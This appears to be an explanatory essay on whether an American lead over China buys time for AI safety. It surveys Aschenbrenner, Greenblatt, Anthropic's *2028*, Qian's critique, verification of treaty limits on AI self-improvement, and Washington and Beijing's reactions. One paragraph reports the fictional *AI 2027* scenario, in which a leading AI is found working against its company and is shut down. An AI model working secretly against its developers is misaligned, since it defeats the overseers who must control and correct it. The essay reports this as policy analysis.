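The idea that a lead could buy time for safety predates the current dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to two years would leave enough time to deal with the dangers of superintelligence, but a lead of one to two months would not. He wanted the US government to ensure the longer lead through a national project with much stricter security.

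*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how a government might use a very short lead. In its "slowdown" ending, the leading American company is about two months ahead of China when it finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. The government gives the company most of its American rivals' computing power. The company then shuts down the suspect AI and builds a more transparent one from an older model. A two-month lead would allow only a two-month delay, so the plan depends on the extra computing power to make up for lost time. Because the scenario is fictional, it isn't evidence that the plan would work.

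Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tied the available time to political will in a 2025 post on LessWrong:

- With a strong international agreement, the world might slow down for about ten years.
- If only the US government made lead time a priority, American developers might spend one to three years on safety.
- If only the leading company cared, it could spend its own lead, which he put at two to nine months.
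- If even the company were unwilling, a small group of concerned employees would have to work with almost no delay.

The current American lead over China falls within his range for a single company. But American companies are so close to each other that using the whole lead for safety would require an agreement among them or a law.

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the paper's favourable scenario, American companies release much more capable models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that companies in both countries would then rush their releases, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

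A lead of 12 to 24 months would provide the year or two that Amodei wants even if Chinese progress didn't depend on American progress at all. But if the United States widened its lead to 13 months by ending distillation, it would also remove much of China's dependence, and *k* would fall towards zero. The delay would then be about 13 months, almost the same as from a seven-month lead with *k* at 0.5. The advantage of widening the lead first is that the United States could see the 13-month lead before slowing down, whereas it can learn the value of *k* only by slowing down.

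Current proposals would use up the time slowly. Even if every new frontier model brought the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposes, and each wait delayed all progress by its full length, a seven-month budget would cover two or three complete waits, and a 14-month budget four to seven. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about a tenth of 14 months. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei might extend it, and that he expects smaller projects to recover part of the lost progress.

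### Would any lead feel large enough?

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argued in December 2026 that no particular number would settle the matter. She calls American anxiety about China more a psychological problem than one of capability. Even people who see that Chinese models are months behind, she argues, point to other areas where China seems strong. She describes a bundle of "but China" arguments, which cover talent, electricity and data, as well as China's success in selling AI, spreading open-weight models and putting them to use.

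She thinks many of these fears are mistaken or have little to do with the frontier:

- **Talent:** well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.
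- **Data:** developers in both countries begin training on much the same internet text, of which only about 1.1 per cent is Chinese. American companies also have a more developed supply of the specialised data that later training needs.

If fear rests on such things, a longer lead in model capability won't remove it, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Amodei's wording is open to this criticism, because aiming for a lead "as large as possible" sets no point at which to start using it for safety.

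Qian's evidence about Washington comes partly from conversations on one trip, so it can't show how most officials would react to a lead of, say, 18 months. Amodei also doesn't ask the United States to wait. According to thezvi, his November essay answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH (part of the annual defence bill), AI Overwatch and Chip Security. ChinaTalk goes further and says the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

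These replies show that some people would slow down at the present lead, but they don't address Qian's point about everyone else. A government could address it by deciding in advance at what lead it would slow down and how it would measure that lead, but the pressures she describes would make such a promise hard to keep.

### Does widening the lead speed up the race?

Some critics see a contradiction in asking the United States both to slow down and to pull further ahead. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, applies the race model by Roussel and colleagues. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The article says that Amodei's plan assumes this would happen and tries to prevent it by limiting China's access to chips, whereas in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it decides that a catastrophe would be worse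 than it had thought. It also criticizes his essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

The model partly supports this criticism, because a longer lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause. But the model doesn't test whether chip controls can slow the laggard enough to make its sprint fail.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

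Anthropic replies that China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the United States has a large advantage. There is little direct evidence for either side. In September 2026, when export controls had been in force for almost four years, the two governments agreed to talk about AI, so restrictions don't rule out talks. But the agreement doesn't show that the restrictions led China to agree, or that China would accept limits on its development while they remain.

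### A slowdown that both sides accept

A joint slowdown could last much longer than either side's lead, because no one would be catching up. Amodei's third step is to seek one in four stages, which, according to The New Indian Express, range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He thinks an agreed global pause is unlikely. One intermediate stage is a speed limit on using AI to improve itself, modeled on the SALT agreements, which capped the number of American and Soviet missiles.

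The New Indian Express objects that nobody can see from outside how fast an AI is improving itself, whereas satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The article compares this problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

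An agreement could limit chips and large data centres instead of self-improvement, because they are easier to track. But according to the article, even Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access to a company, could check more directly what it is doing. Anthropic has begun working with some, but an agreement with China would require evaluators to have similar access to Chinese companies.

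*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a lead gives the leader more time to respond if the other side violates an agreement. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to run at half speed. If China secretly returned to full speed and didn't depend on American progress, it would take 14 months to catch up, which is how long inspectors would have to notice. If both countries had agreed to pause completely, inspectors would have seven months. A lead can therefore support an agreement as well as substitute for one, but only if the leader hasn't already used it up.

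### Washington and Beijing

Neither Donald Trump nor European governments welcomed Amodei's proposal. Trump described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Trump thinks the United States is ahead and must stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports. If the winner does take everything, almost any slowdown looks too risky for the country in the lead.

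Beijing objected to the restrictions that came with Amodei's AI slowdown plan. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists his requests to Washington, including a crackdown on China's remote access to foreign data centres. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stirring up fear and confrontation would only harm global AI governance, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. A commentary in the party newspaper Global Times argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control.

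The two governments nevertheless agreed on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The United States calls the talks the "super intelligence" dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

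In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation. He also credited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with American companies, with supporting steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline could help each side learn about an accident before it spreads, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.
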